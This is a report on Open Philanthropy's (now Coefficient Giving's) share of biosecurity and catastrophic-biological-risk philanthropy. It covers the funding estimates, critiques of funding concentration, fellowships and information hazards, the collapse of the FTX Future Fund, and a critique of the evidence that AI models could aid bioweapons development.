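# Open Philanthropy's share of biosecurity funding and concerns about concentration

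## Who pays for work on catastrophic biological risk

Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and withstand outbreaks of disease, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Most of it deals with familiar dangers such as influenza and drug-resistant bacteria, and governments provide most of the funding. A small part of the field focuses on global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR), the risk of a biological event so severe that it does lasting damage to civilization worldwide. People in this part of the field worry especially about engineered pathogens. Some of their work would be unusual for a public health department, such as stockpiling respirators so that power stations can keep running through a pandemic far worse than COVID-19.

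The largest philanthropic funder of GCBR work has long been Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It has close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, and to act on them. Critics have complained about funding concentration, in which one or a few funders supply most of a field's money. They argue that such a funder ends up setting the research agenda and influencing who gets hired, and that the organizations and people it funds lose some of their independence. How serious this concern is depends first on the funder's share, which in early 2024 was about 3 percent or about 70 percent, depending on which field is measured.

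### The funder and its biosecurity program

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. It became an independent organization in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Between 2014 and its renaming as Coefficient Giving, it directed more than $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the effective altruism community among the causes Tuna and Moskovitz have funded, along with global health, animal rights and AI safety.

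When it changed its name, the organization also turned its program areas into funds that any large donor can join (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Alexander Berger, the chief executive, reported in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organization directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which a little over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures. Roughly four fifths therefore came from the couple behind Good Ventures. The outside money has gone mostly to global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, and in March 2026 the biosecurity fund's own page named Good Ventures as its only partner. The organization's biosecurity funding therefore probably comes from that couple's fortune alone. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, wrote that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures are accelerating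 their spending, partly to create opportunities for donors they expect to arrive later.

In spring 2026 Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team invited applications under four headings in its *Request for Proposals*. "Transmission suppression" covers ways to keep people from breathing in a pathogen, such as respirators, air filters and disinfectant vapors. Technical safeguards include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tools that detect when someone is using an AI model to pursue a biological weapon. The other two headings are policy advocacy and field-building, which means fellowships, events and media projects that bring new people into the work. Mirror bacteria come up under several headings. These are hypothetical microbes made of mirror images of the molecules that known life uses, and some biologists fear that immune systems would fail to recognize them.

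In its call for proposals, the team placed early-warning sequencing, germicidal ultraviolet light and medical countermeasures outside its core priorities and told applicants in those areas that they were less likely to be funded. But two months before the deadline, Berger's letter had described detection systems and rapid countermeasures as two of the four pillars of the team's plan against engineered pandemics. The call's core priorities evidently do not include everything the team thinks important.

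Open Philanthropy's past grants have been varied. A list it published before it was renamed includes $6.5 million for the Council on Strategic Risks, a security policy institute, and $5.1 million for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. SecureBio, a nonprofit, received $3.4 million for a project that looks for new pathogens by sequencing genetic material from the environment. The drug company Exscientia received $2.3 million for work on an antiviral approach. The smallest grant on the list was $7,500 for a networking event.

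The funder's grants database showed $191 million for this area in February 2024. By March 2026 the total had passed $260 million, in more than 140 grants, according to a copy of the biosecurity fund's page in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving — Blueprint Biosecurity General Support (2024)*. Most of the growth is recent. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, an update from around the start of September 2026, Coefficient Giving put its biosecurity grants at $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. The lifetime total has surely risen well beyond $260 million, but the 2026 figure can't simply be added to it, because the March total may already include some of that year's grants.

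### Counting everyone else's money

Calculating Open Philanthropy's share of biosecurity philanthropy requires an estimate of total philanthropic funding, and the fullest one available dates from early 2024. A researcher on contract to Open Philanthropy spent about 40 hours on it, including about 34 reviewing foundations one by one. The researcher searched for terms such as "bioterrorism", "far-UVC" (ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs) and "influenza" together with words like "grant" and "foundation", and noted every foundation that appeared in the first five to ten pages of results. The researcher filled some of the gaps using the websites and annual reports of well-known biosecurity organizations, some of which name their donors.

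The researcher listed more than a hundred foundations and set a low and a high figure for each one's yearly biosecurity spending, using annual reports and grant databases where they existed, and generally took the midpoint. The low figures add up to about $780 million and the high ones to about $1.6 billion.

| Funder | Estimated biosecurity giving per year ($ million) | Low to high | Main areas |
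|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Trust | 374 | single figure | Vaccines, drug resistance, surveillance, basic research |
| Gates Foundation | 328 | 194–462 | Vaccines, surveillance, treatments |
| CEPI | 177 | 27–327 | Vaccines |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | 109 | 17–202 | Basic research, drug resistance |
| Rockefeller Foundation | 38 | 32–45 | Surveillance, vaccines, health systems |
| FluLab | 32 | 26–37 | Surveillance |
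| Open Philanthropy | 30 | single figure | GCBR |
| Effective Giving | 10 | single figure | GCBR |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 1.7 | single figure | GCBR |
| Founders Pledge | 1.0 | single figure | GCBR |

*Selected funders from the early-2024 estimate, with amounts rounded.*

Some of the ranges are very wide. CEPI, an international coalition that pays for vaccine development, gets part of its money from the Gates Foundation, and the researcher could not tell how much of CEPI's spending came from the foundation. For CEPI's low figure, the researcher assumed that its spending overlapped completely with the foundation's, and for the high figure that there was no overlap.

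The midpoints come to about $1.2 billion, which the researcher thought was too high. A second calculation started from worldwide philanthropy for health, which is around $130 billion a year. Biosecurity gets roughly 1 percent of health budgets, which gives $1.3 billion. The researcher treated that as a ceiling, averaged it with the $780 million floor, and estimated about $1 billion.

The second calculation is less reliable than the first. The researcher tried five ways of estimating health philanthropy, and the highest result was more than six times the lowest. The 1 percent figure also relied on a mistaken estimate that the US government spent about $88 billion a year on biosecurity. A reader pointed out that this was a budget request spread over five years, and the researcher corrected the figure to $24.3 billion for 2023. The researcher acknowledged that 1 percent was now even more likely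 to be too high, but did not change the $1 billion estimate.

Another reader noticed that the breakdown by subject was wrong because the researcher had forgotten to divide each foundation's money among the areas it supports. After the correction, vaccines come to about $309 million a year, disease surveillance to $205 million and research on how pathogens cause disease to $197 million. GCBR priorities fall from $42 million to just under $38 million, a little less than 4 percent of the total. Neither correction changes the totals for individual funders.

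### Three percent and seventy percent

Open Philanthropy's $30 million is 3 percent of the estimated $1 billion total. The researcher was about 70 percent confident that the true total lay between $500 million and $2 billion, which would put the share between 1.5 and 6 percent, so no plausible error in the total would make Open Philanthropy dominant. Allowing for the uncertainty, the researcher ranked it between fourth and eighth among biosecurity funders. Wellcome and Gates together supply about 60 percent of the money in the full list, so concerns about concentration in biosecurity philanthropy at large apply first to them. (The Gates Foundation has also received money from Open Philanthropy to pass on to other groups.) Governments spend far more than any of these funders. The US government alone spent about 800 times as much on biosecurity in 2023 as Open Philanthropy gave in a year.

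Among funders giving more than about £1 million a year, the researcher classed four under GCBR priorities: Open Philanthropy at $30 million, Effective Giving at $10 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund at $1.7 million and Founders Pledge at $1 million. Open Philanthropy accounts for 70 percent of the $42.7 million total. This percentage is calculated from the researcher's amounts and does not appear in the estimate.

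Open Philanthropy's 70 percent is its share of the $42.7 million from four funders, all EA-aligned or close to it, so the total leaves out whatever other donors give to GCBR work. A reader asked whether EA funders as a group, including Open Philanthropy, supply more than 80 percent of all GCBR philanthropy, reasoning that GCBR work gets at most 5 percent of biosecurity giving and that EA funders account for about 4 percent. The researcher agreed, though without great confidence. People who quote the 80 percent for Open Philanthropy alone are overstating its share. If EA funders supply 80 percent of GCBR philanthropy and Open Philanthropy supplies 70 percent of their part, its share of the whole is 56 percent, which is still more than all other donors combined.

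Even that estimate is uncertain, because the researcher sorted money by who gave it, counting everything from the four EA-aligned funders as GCBR work and nothing from Wellcome or Gates. But a vaccine platform that can switch quickly to a new virus would be useful in a catastrophic pandemic whoever paid for it. Open Philanthropy's own biosecurity grants include $1 million to the company Eradivir for an influenza drug, which would presumably have been classed as "therapeutics" if another foundation had funded it. The researcher acknowledged that the categories overlap and called trying to draw clean lines around the field a "doomed project". If just 2 percent of the other foundations' money counted as GCBR work, Open Philanthropy's share would drop to about half.

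The claim that Open Philanthropy dominates biosecurity funding holds best for work explicitly aimed at reducing catastrophic risk. The researcher looked for funding for this work from outside EA and found very little. The established policy institutes that do such work, including the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, had all taken Open Philanthropy grants.

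These GCBR shares exclude government money. The researcher guessed that governments, especially the US government, pay for most GCBR-specific work, but did not try to measure their spending. Including it could change the shares considerably for laboratory science. It would probably change them less for advocacy, since a group that wants stricter rules for government-funded research can't easily rely on government grants.

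Open Philanthropy commissioned and paid for the estimate, and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs its biosecurity program, gave feedback, although the researcher stated that the views were not the funder's. It is hard to say which way this would bias the result, because a funder might want to look small or might want its chosen cause to look neglected. The most important figure, $30 million, matches what Coefficient Giving later reported for 2024. The researcher put the likely error in the $1 billion total at a factor of two to three, or about five after allowing for disagreement over what counts as biosecurity.

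Part of the funder's dominance follows from the way it picks causes. It weighs how many people a problem affects, how much philanthropy could do about it, and how little other philanthropists already give, which it calls neglectedness (Coefficient Giving describes all three tests). A funder that looks for causes with few other donors will often become their biggest donor, at least until others follow.

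All of this describes early 2024. A count two years earlier would have been different. *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a guide for philanthropists, reports that the field lost millions of dollars when the philanthropies linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and other funders left. No comparable count of the whole field seems to have appeared since 2024. Coefficient Giving's $150 million for the first eight months or so of 2026 is five times the figure in the 2024 estimate. It would be about 13 percent of all biosecurity philanthropy if other foundations' giving had not changed, but it has, and the 2024 list doesn't include new donors such as the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds about a quarter of the company OpenAI.

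## From 2016: one funder's effect on research and hiring

Open Philanthropy entered a field that already had established institutions and had previously relied heavily on one private donor. When GiveWell researchers began looking into biosecurity in 2013, they found about $5.6 billion in government funding for civilian programs in 2012, though less than a tenth of it went to programs devoted solely to biosecurity. Private funding was scarce. Their review, Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity*, lists only one philanthropy with a dedicated program, the Skoll Global Threats Fund, which spent about $1.5 million on biosecurity in 2011.

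The earlier donor was the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which left the field in 2010. By its own account, it put $44.1 million into biosecurity over ten years and funded the center that is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Paula Olsiewski, a Sloan program director, said in GiveWell's *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013* (2013) that staff studied the field, vetted possible grantees and then invited proposals from a small number of people and organizations. Some of the subjects would be familiar to Coefficient Giving's applicants today, such as better air filtration in large buildings and ways to stop people from ordering the DNA of dangerous viruses by mail.

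So reliance on one funder was not new, and Sloan's departure suggests what can happen when such a funder leaves. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations left too, yet Olsiewski said that many of Sloan's grantees were still working on biosecurity three years later. Other funding was available because US biodefense spending had risen more than twentyfold between 2000 and 2010. Sloan takes some credit for that increase, but the anthrax attacks of 2001 surely contributed more. The center now at Johns Hopkins survived largely on government grants and contracts. Open Philanthropy's staff later judged that the center's influence on policy had weakened, and they blamed tight budgets, reliance on government money and fading official interest.

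### The first large grants

One of Open Philanthropy's first biosecurity grants went to the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, now called the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. This group of former politicians and officials was preparing recommendations for US policy under Joe Lieberman, a former senator, and Tom Ridge, a former secretary of homeland security. By February 2015 the panel had raised only about $125,000 and had postponed a meeting because its funding was uncertain. All of its early money came from the biodefense industry. Open Philanthropy gave it $300,000 that April, about half the cost of its first phase. Good Ventures' *Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense* dates the next grant, of $1.3 million, to August 2016. More followed, including four from 2020 to 2025 listed in Open Philanthropy's *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense*, and together they come to almost $19 million.

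The Johns Hopkins center received much more, with a grant of $16 million over three years in January 2017. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) describes it as the funder's largest biosecurity grant up to then. The funder expected the center's yearly budget to grow from $5.3 million to about $8 million. It presented the grant as a gain in independence, since the center's senior staff were spending much of their time raising and managing government money. But the grant came to about $5.3 million a year, or two thirds of the enlarged budget, so the center reduced its dependence on the government by becoming much more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

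Most of the money was unrestricted, and the center planned to devote only about a third of its funding and staff time to global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy accepted this because general preparedness, such as disease surveillance and systems for distributing drugs, would also help in a catastrophe. But it described the center as "open to receiving ongoing input from us" and planned to give feedback on which projects should come first.

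Open Philanthropy renewed its support for the center with $20.2 million in September 2019 and gave another $10 million in 2023. Including a 2016 fellowship grant, the total is about $49 million. That is more than Sloan spent on the whole field in a decade, though perhaps not after adjusting for inflation.

The third large grantee was the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit that works to reduce the risks from weapons of mass destruction. It received a three-year, $6 million grant in October 2017. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Nuclear Threat Initiative* that it did not expect NTI to share its degree of focus on catastrophic risk, but that NTI seemed open to such work. The stated purpose of the 2021 and 2023 grants to NTI was to reduce GCBRs. NTI's priorities may have moved toward the funder's, or the funder may have become more specific about what it was paying for.

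| Date | Recipient | Amount ($ million) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense | 0.3 | Policy recommendations |
| August 2016 | Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense | 1.8 | General support, including $0.5 million added in February 2017 |
| October 2016 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | 2.7 | Fellowship for early-career professionals |
| October 2016 | Stanford University | 0.6 | One researcher's policy work |
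| January 2017 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | 16.0 | General support and work on catastrophic risks |
| March 2017 | Georgetown University | 3.5 | Policy research |
| October 2017 | Nuclear Threat Initiative | 6.0 | Biosecurity program |
| January 2018 | Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense | 2.6 | General support |
| September 2019 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | 20.2 | Renewal, including the fellowship |

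*Selected Open Philanthropy biosecurity grants, 2015–2019. The Georgetown date is that of the university's announcement.*

### Lentzos's criticism

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, criticized this spending in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019. Biosecurity covers risks ranging from natural outbreaks through laboratory accidents and reckless research to deliberate attacks, and she argued that global catastrophes are among the least likely of these. In her view, Open Philanthropy's money was "absorbing much of the field's experienced research capacity" and turning experts' attention to such catastrophes. She also argued that its large grants gave a few chosen organizations outsized influence, and that a private body that doesn't answer to any state was gaining influence over international policy faster than scholars could study its effects. Lentzos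 warned that the change in the field's thinking might be irreversible.

Open Philanthropy's own account of its grants supports part of the argument about scarce experts. In *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*, on the 2016 fellowship grant, Open Philanthropy called the small pool of experts a "rate-limiting factor" in its efforts to expand the field. About $1.5 million a year of the center's 2017 grant was for buying staff time, so that its experts could turn down other projects. But the center itself considered those projects less important, and most of its work was still supposed to be on general preparedness.

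Open Philanthropy concentrated its early money on a few recipients, as Lentzos said. Other recipients included a Georgetown center, which announced a $3.5 million grant in Georgetown University Medical Center's *Georgetown Global Health Center Receives $3.5M Grant for Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2017). Another grant funded a single named researcher at Stanford, according to Good Ventures' *Center for International Security and Cooperation*. Sloan had also picked a small number of grantees, so such concentration was normal for private funders in the field.

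Open Philanthropy's funding influenced policy, as the funder had intended. The biodefense panel planned to spend part of its 2016 grant on a government relations firm. Open Philanthropy noted in its explanation of the grant that House and Senate bills reflected two of the panel's main recommendations, a White House coordinating council and a national biodefense strategy. It acknowledged that similar bills might have appeared anyway. Open Philanthropy also gave the US National Academies $452,545 toward a meeting on how countries should govern dual-use research, which could be used for harm as well as good.

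### How unlikely is a catastrophe?

Much of the disagreement depends on whether Lentzos was right to call these catastrophes extremely unlikely. She had given her reasons earlier, mainly about terrorism. In 2014 she argued that synthetic biology is harder than it looks and that even experts struggle to make a pathogen more dangerous. *Ignore Bill Gates* (Lentzos, 2017) added that terrorists tend to choose readily available weapons with a track record. Few have considered biological agents, and very few biological attacks are on record.

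She was much more worried about states. She wrote that governments and the groups they sponsor may have the skills to build sophisticated weapons, and that new technology could make such weapons more precise and harder to trace. She wanted countries to modernize the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons, and to be open about their own biodefense programs.

These arguments count against terrorism as the likely cause of a catastrophe, but GCBRs also include state weapons, accidents and natural pandemics. Open Philanthropy was funding work on some of Lentzos's concerns. It said a later $1.9 million grant to NTI was partly for strengthening the convention and reducing biological threats from states. *The Urgent Need for an Overhaul of Global Biorisk Management*, which Lentzos co-wrote for the Combating Terrorism Center in 2022, warned about laboratory accidents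 and weak international oversight of high-risk research, which is close to the subject of the National Academies meeting. The two sides seem to have been closer in practice than the 2019 article suggests.

*Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, a guide from the EA careers organization 80,000 Hours, argues that an unlikely event can still be worth preparing for if it would be bad enough, especially if few others are doing so. It also argues that existing work in biodefense and public health often overlooks risks of this size. This is a good reason to fund the work, but it doesn't settle how much of a small field's expertise the work should take up.

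Lentzos's view of the technical barriers is also becoming dated. In 2017 she expected them to last through the near and medium term, but Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* now argues that progress in AI and biotechnology could create biological threats worse than those found in nature.

### Replies to Lentzos, and what researchers said

Lentzos's article prompted an online discussion among people interested in EA, and several defended the funder. One, who advised philanthropists for a living and admitted to being biased, thought Lentzos was treating the field's money as a fixed sum, when Open Philanthropy could also support other subjects if they needed funding. This is a fair point about money, but it applies less to experts' time, which is harder to increase quickly.

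The same adviser argued that other funders steer research too. Governments plan around election cycles and give little weight to the rest of the world, and people not yet born can't vote, so philanthropy may be better placed to protect them. That may be a reason to want private funders in the field, but it doesn't make them accountable. The adviser also found it odd to describe researchers as highly intelligent yet easily swayed by a rich donor. Perhaps Open Philanthropy's arguments had persuaded them. But when an argument comes with a grant, it is hard for anyone, including the researcher, to tell whether the argument or the money was persuasive.

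The most damaging reply was that Lentzos had described few concrete harms. The person who started the discussion made this point, and suspected that Lentzos mainly wanted to show that people could criticize Open Philanthropy without suffering for it. If researchers did fear repercussions, that would help explain why there were few public examples, but it would not show that the harms exist.

This person had also talked to biosecurity researchers and become convinced that one funder can strongly influence a field's direction. The researchers were excited to have a major new funder but "leery" of the sudden change in which research could most easily get money. Some established researchers had moved toward work on GCBRs, which they saw as a valid concern, though not one that should overwhelm everything else.

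This account is weak evidence. It doesn't give names or say how many people were involved, because its author kept the details private so that researchers would keep speaking freely. The author also warned that the summary might reflect personal interpretation as much as what the researchers thought. Another participant suggested surveying leading people in the field about how the new money had changed it. Such a survey would have been far more useful, but no one seems to have done one.

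### The Gates Foundation

Lentzos had made a similar complaint about another wealthy donor, Bill Gates, two years earlier. Gates had told a security conference in Munich that bioterrorism could kill tens of millions of people, and later, in London, he put the figure at 30 million. Lentzos thought he was doing the field a disservice by drawing attention to amateurs instead of national militaries. In the later discussion of Open Philanthropy, one participant mentioned that critics accuse the Gates Foundation of crowding out primary health care by focusing on vaccination and particular diseases, but had not checked whether this was true.

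The two funders have sometimes supported the same projects. Both paid for the Global Health Security Index, which compares how prepared countries are for epidemics. Open Philanthropy's part included a July 2018 grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), according to NTI's *NTI Receives Grant to Further Efforts to Counter Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*. Open Philanthropy also paid for Event 201, an October 2019 exercise about a fictional coronavirus pandemic that the Gates Foundation helped the Johns Hopkins center and the World Economic Forum host. Both projects involved organizations that already relied on Open Philanthropy, so the Gates Foundation's involvement did not create a separate center of expertise.

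The Gates Foundation gives far more to biosecurity than Open Philanthropy does, but mostly for vaccines, treatments and surveillance, and a think tank that wants to study engineered pandemics can't use a vaccine grant to pay its analysts. The early-2024 funding estimate, *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, also pointed out how little philanthropy goes to policy advocacy. In 2017 Open Philanthropy expected other donors to pay for some of NTI's individual projects, but thought NTI's biosecurity program was unlikely to get much general support elsewhere. General support pays for permanent staff and lets an organization choose its own projects, so a group that can get it from only one donor has good reason to keep that donor happy.

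### Fellowships, scholarships and jobs

Open Philanthropy has also affected who enters the field. In October 2016 it granted the Johns Hopkins center $2.7 million over three years for the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative, which takes about 28 fellows a year and introduces them to senior experts. The Department of Defense had paid for the program's first five years but was not planning to renew its support, so without the grant the program might have shrunk or closed. The fellowship covered biosecurity broadly, and Open Philanthropy hoped it would eventually help put better-qualified people into government leadership positions.

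The funder's own scholarships were more selective. They began in May 2018 with about $570,000 for five people, according to Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Biosecurity Scholarships (2022)* records a further $2.4 million in January 2022. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity Scholarships* describes the program as mainly for people whose "chief interest" was GCBRs and their effect on humanity's very long-run future. Applicants had to describe their broader views on global catastrophic risks, and those who wanted to study something more general had to show how it would lead to work on GCBRs.

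A funder can shape a field this way without telling any researcher what to conclude. It selects students who already share its priorities, and some of them later apply for jobs at organizations it supports. The scholarship program gave its example of a suitable degree as a doctoral track at Johns Hopkins that included mentoring from the Center for Health Security. Open Philanthropy could therefore fund both a student's degree and the center that mentored the student. But it spent little on these programs compared with its grants to institutions, and no one seems to have counted how many people now working in biosecurity came through them.

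People also move between the funder and its grantees. Jaime Yassif took part in the Emerging Leaders program in 2012 and later became Open Philanthropy's program officer for biosecurity, where she investigated the 2017 grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). NTI later announced that she had joined it as a senior fellow to carry out projects under the later $1.9 million grant, which Claire Zabel, another Open Philanthropy staff member, had investigated. Moves like this are hard to avoid in a small field, and nothing in the public record suggests that anyone acted improperly. Still, young researchers can see that their next grant and job may depend on the same few people.

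### Information hazards and deference

In 2023 a researcher who held one of the scholarships complained that Open Philanthropy was acting as gatekeeper for essentially all efforts to build an EA community in biosecurity. The researcher said its staff had very little time and were more cautious than even other experts about information hazards, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. As a result, the researcher said, newcomers couldn't learn how the staff judged threats, let alone challenge those judgments, and ended up deferring to senior people without understanding their reasons.

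A colleague who commented on a draft described a "gospel" of approved ideas. Newcomers would ask whether someone was going to work on protective equipment or ultraviolet light, as if those were the only options. Secrecy also made it harder to persuade outsiders. The scholarship holder calculated, for example, that powered respirators for 1 percent of the world's population would cost $40 billion, at $500 each, and would last only about five years. Anyone asking a government for that much money has to explain what kind of pathogen would justify it, which advocates are reluctant to discuss. David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts that the risk of human extinction is as high as many in EA believe, wrote that senior figures had refused to give him details on the same grounds.

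There is a good case for caution, because a method can't be taken back once it is public, and people were making that case before Open Philanthropy entered the field. In 2001 Australian scientists working on mousepox found by accident that a simple genetic change made the virus far deadlier to mice. A decade later, researchers adapted H5N1 bird flu to spread between ferrets. A US advisory board at first opposed publishing the work, but it later appeared. The scholarship holder agreed that the danger was real and asked for better ways to manage it, such as clearer guidance, a hotline for newcomers and a secure forum. A member of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team had already helped write some guidance, but experienced people disagreed about whether it was too strict or too lax.

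The complaint comes from one person, with support from several anonymous colleagues, and concerns the EA part of the field, so it doesn't show that Open Philanthropy controls hiring in biosecurity generally. But it points to a problem that concentration makes worse. When there is only one large funder, its staff's view of what is safe to discuss can easily spread to the whole field, because researchers who find it too secretive can't take their ideas to another.

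Effective Giving, the second-largest GCBR funder in the 2024 estimate, was also secretive. The person in charge of its biosecurity grants replied that the field was secretive partly because of information hazards, but also because publishing takes time and funders worry about public relations and upsetting future donors. The grantmaker thought these other obstacles would be easier to overcome than information hazards, and said that Effective Giving still had much to improve.

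## From 2022: the FTX collapse and disputed research on AI

For about eight months in 2022, GCBR work had a second large funder. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of the best-known donors in EA and was worth $26 billion at his peak. In late February, his foundation opened the FTX Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. In *Announcing the Future Fund*, the fund promised to give at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. Its main interests included AI safety and reducing catastrophic biological risk.

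### What the Future Fund paid for

By the end of June 2022, the Future Fund had already made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*. Thirty of these, worth about $30 million, came under "biorisk and recovery from catastrophe", which received more money than AI. Open Philanthropy gave about the same amount to biosecurity in all of 2024. But a third of the Future Fund's $30 million went to a single investment in HelixNano, a company working on a COVID-19 vaccine.

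| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| HelixNano | $10 million (investment) | Early trials of a vaccine against all COVID-19 variants |
| Stanford University | $1.5 million | Seed grants for preventing the next pandemic |
| SecureBio | $1.2 million | Staff for DNA screening, early warning and protective equipment |
| MITRE | $485,000 (declined) | Research on bioweapons security |
| 1Day Sooner | $350,000 | Pandemic preparedness and access to vaccines |
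| A law graduate at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $175,000 | Research and writing on biosecurity |

*Selected Future Fund grants and offers related to biosecurity, 2022.*

Nick Beckstead, one of the new fund's leaders, had worked at Open Philanthropy, and SecureBio, the Johns Hopkins center and the Council on Strategic Risks received money from both funders. About $18 million of the $30 million went to three projects that the Future Fund's own staff had found. Beckstead and colleagues had expected other funders to pay for most of the best projects of this kind anyway, so some of this money may only have replaced Open Philanthropy's.

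The fund also tried to find projects that other funders would miss. It gave more than a hundred people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each to recommend grants, and usually approved their choices within three days. One recommender proposed a grant for a law student after reading his paper on the Biological Weapons Convention. The fund approved it within 24 hours, and the student (the law graduate in the table) took the grant instead of a job at a law firm.

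An open call for applications brought in biosecurity projects the staff might not otherwise have considered, on better protective equipment and pathogen sterilization. But the fund chose its recommenders partly because they shared its values, and the recommenders directed only about $1 million to biological risk. Most of the promising applications to the open call came from people already in EA or working on the fund's priorities. One reader of the update pointed out that the call had been open for only three weeks, which gave outsiders with full-time jobs little time to develop a proposal.

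### The collapse

The Future Fund's team resigned on November 10, 2022, as Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues said they had "fundamental questions" about the legitimacy of the business that financed the fund, and that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its commitments.

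About $90 million in promised grants would never arrive, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*. It isn't clear how much of this was for biosecurity. If biosecurity's share was the same as in the June total, the field lost about $20 million, but that is only a guess.

Groups that had already received their money faced the risk that the bankruptcy estate might try to take it back. 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit, told Bloomberg News that it had not spent its $350,000 and had no immediate plans to. It had already spent an earlier $25,000 from a company named in the bankruptcy filing. Some university researchers never received their grants, while others tried to repay theirs before being ordered to, according to a Reuters report summarized by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023). ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom,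 agreed in 2023 to return a grant for reporting on biosecurity, which had come from the Bankman-Fried family's foundation rather than the Future Fund. MITRE, a research organization, did not face this risk because it had turned down the Future Fund's offer, for reasons it would not explain.

After the collapse, Open Philanthropy paused most of its grants for work on the long-term future. It made exceptions for urgent requests, existing commitments and grantees whose work would otherwise be seriously disrupted. On November 16 it invited applications from Future Fund grantees in its focus areas, including biosecurity, whose money had never arrived or who wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy did not promise to replace the grants, and said it would judge the applicants alongside its other funding opportunities.

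The Future Fund added little security to the field, although having a second funder usually helps and FTX's money came from a different fortune than Moskovitz and Tuna's. More than a hundred people could recommend its grants, but all the money depended on one business, so the grants failed together. An organization that had hired people because of a promised grant could end up worse off than if it had never applied. Because the two funders liked the same kinds of projects, most of the stranded grantees could turn to only one other large funder, Open Philanthropy, which was pausing much of its own grantmaking at the time. The field therefore relied on Open Philanthropy more than before, though Open Philanthropy had not caused this.

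The scandal also hurt biosecurity's reputation. Cheney (2022) reported in *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development?* that Tim Ogden, who chaired GiveWell's board, worried that ridicule of EA's interest in the far future would spread to pandemic preparedness. The virologist Angela Rasmussen was harsher, accusing Bankman-Fried and his brother, who ran the advocacy group Guarding Against Pandemics, of paying for campaigns that antagonized legitimate virologists. Lentzos had worried that money would draw experts away from more likely dangers, but Rasmussen thought this money was doing active harm. Open Philanthropy was not her target, but it supported some of the same organizations.

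### Founders Pledge

Founders Pledge, whose members are entrepreneurs who promise part of their wealth to charity, started its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund in the same year. It also published *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a guide for donors that draws on interviews from 2023. The guide argues that the worst pandemics receive disproportionately little attention even though they would do disproportionate harm. It recommends measures that would work against any pathogen, partly because donors can discuss them without revealing which pathogens are most dangerous.

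Founders Pledge reported that the field had lost money from FTX and other departing funders, and that many traditional philanthropies were tired of pandemics after COVID-19. Governments were tired of them too, according to Tom Inglesby, the director of the Johns Hopkins center. A former senior US official told the guide's author that if philanthropists didn't pay for this work, nobody would.

Founders Pledge had only about $1 million a year for biosecurity, so it could do little to fill the gap. It is also less separate from Open Philanthropy than a donor might expect. Christian Ruhl, who wrote the guide and managed the fund from its start, left Founders Pledge in 2025 and joined Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team. His biography on the guide's page still describes him as the fund's manager, so either the page is out of date or he manages the fund's grants while working for Open Philanthropy.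 His move doesn't show that Open Philanthropy influenced the fund's earlier decisions. But it was another move within a small group of specialists, like Jaime Yassif's from Open Philanthropy to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, so a donor looking for a second opinion may end up asking someone from the same group.

### "Propaganda or Science"

By 2023 people working on biosecurity had begun to worry that AI chatbots could help someone make a biological weapon. The worry applied especially to open models, which anyone can download and modify, because a company can't take one back after releasing it. Some policy papers argued that companies should not release the most capable future models this way. One of these papers came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. Late that year a pseudonymous writer followed up every citation about biological risk in it and published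 an essay about them called "Propaganda or Science".

The writer proposed two tests for the evidence. Researchers should show that a model gives people information they couldn't easily find elsewhere, such as through a search engine. They should also show that a lack of information stops people from making these weapons, rather than a lack of laboratory skill or materials. None of the cited work passed both tests. Some of it was statements by AI companies without the underlying data. One review article discussed ways AI might help an attacker but called the risks "still largely speculative".

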